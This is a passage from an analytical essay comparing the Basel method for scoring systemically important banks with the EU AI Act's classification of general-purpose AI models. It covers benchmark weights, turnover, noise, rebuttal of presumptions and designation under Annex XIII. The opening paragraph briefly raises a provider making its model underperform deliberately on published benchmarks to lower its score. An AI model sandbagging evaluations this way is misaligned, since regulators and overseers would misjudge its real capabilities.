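The Committee also publishes the indicator weights so that banks can see how to lower their scores, because a bank that permanently shrinks or simplifies its business does less damage if it fails. A lower benchmark score is good news only if the model really is less capable. Published benchmark weights would help a provider that wanted to remove a dangerous skill, but they would equally help one that wanted its model to underperform deliberately.

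The formula itself would be harder to copy. The invented bank's €34 trillion in custody is part of what would make its failure disruptive, whereas a physics score of 60% is only a sign of what a model might do elsewhere. Bank indicators also stay in use much longer. Twelve of the 13 have figures going back to the end of 2013, while Artificial Analysis replaced or revised all ten evaluations in its index between January and October 2026. The Basel Committee used to review its method every three years and switched to continuous monitoring in 2021 (*G-SIB assessment methodology review process*, 2021). Besides monitoring, an AI regulator would need to keep replacing or revising its benchmarks.

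The two kinds of standard also change differently. If a bank with 5% of every total doubled in size, every other bank's score would fall by just under 5%, ignoring the effect of the cap. The AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones, so one strong release can raise the standard for every other model, as Claude Opus 5 did on the Artificial Analysis index.

Benchmark scores also contain sampling noise, because they depend on which questions happened to be in the test. A bank's accounts can contain mistakes, but the difference between 129 and 131 points doesn't come from this kind of noise, so a sharp cut-off is easier to defend for banks. For AI models close to the line, the macroeconomic procedure may be the better guide, since its scores lead to closer examination rather than decide the classification.

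### Presumption, rebuttal and designation compared

The AI Act already combines a number with judgment, but it does so in a different order.

| Framework | Effect of the numbers | Role of judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basel score | Classification at 130 points | Supervisors can change the result in rare cases, with documented reasons |
| Macroeconomic scoreboard | A warning | The Commission decides whether to review a country and what the review finds |
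| AI Act, compute above 10^25 | A presumption | The provider can try to rebut it, and the Commission decides |
| AI Act, other models | No automatic effect | The Commission can designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII |

Both the Act and the Basel standard make it harder to leave the class than to stay in it. Under the Act, a provider must manifestly call the presumption into question, and under Basel, a home supervisor needs especially strong reasons to lower its own bank's requirement. But the Basel score combines 13 indicators chosen to measure importance, while the Act has only the compute threshold.

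A published score makes it easier for outsiders to check a decision. When supervisors add a bank with 120 points to the list, everyone can see that they went ten points below the cut-off and can ask whether their reasons justify it. Designations under Annex XIII have no published score to compare against, so even if the Commission explained its reasons carefully, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had treated two similar models alike.
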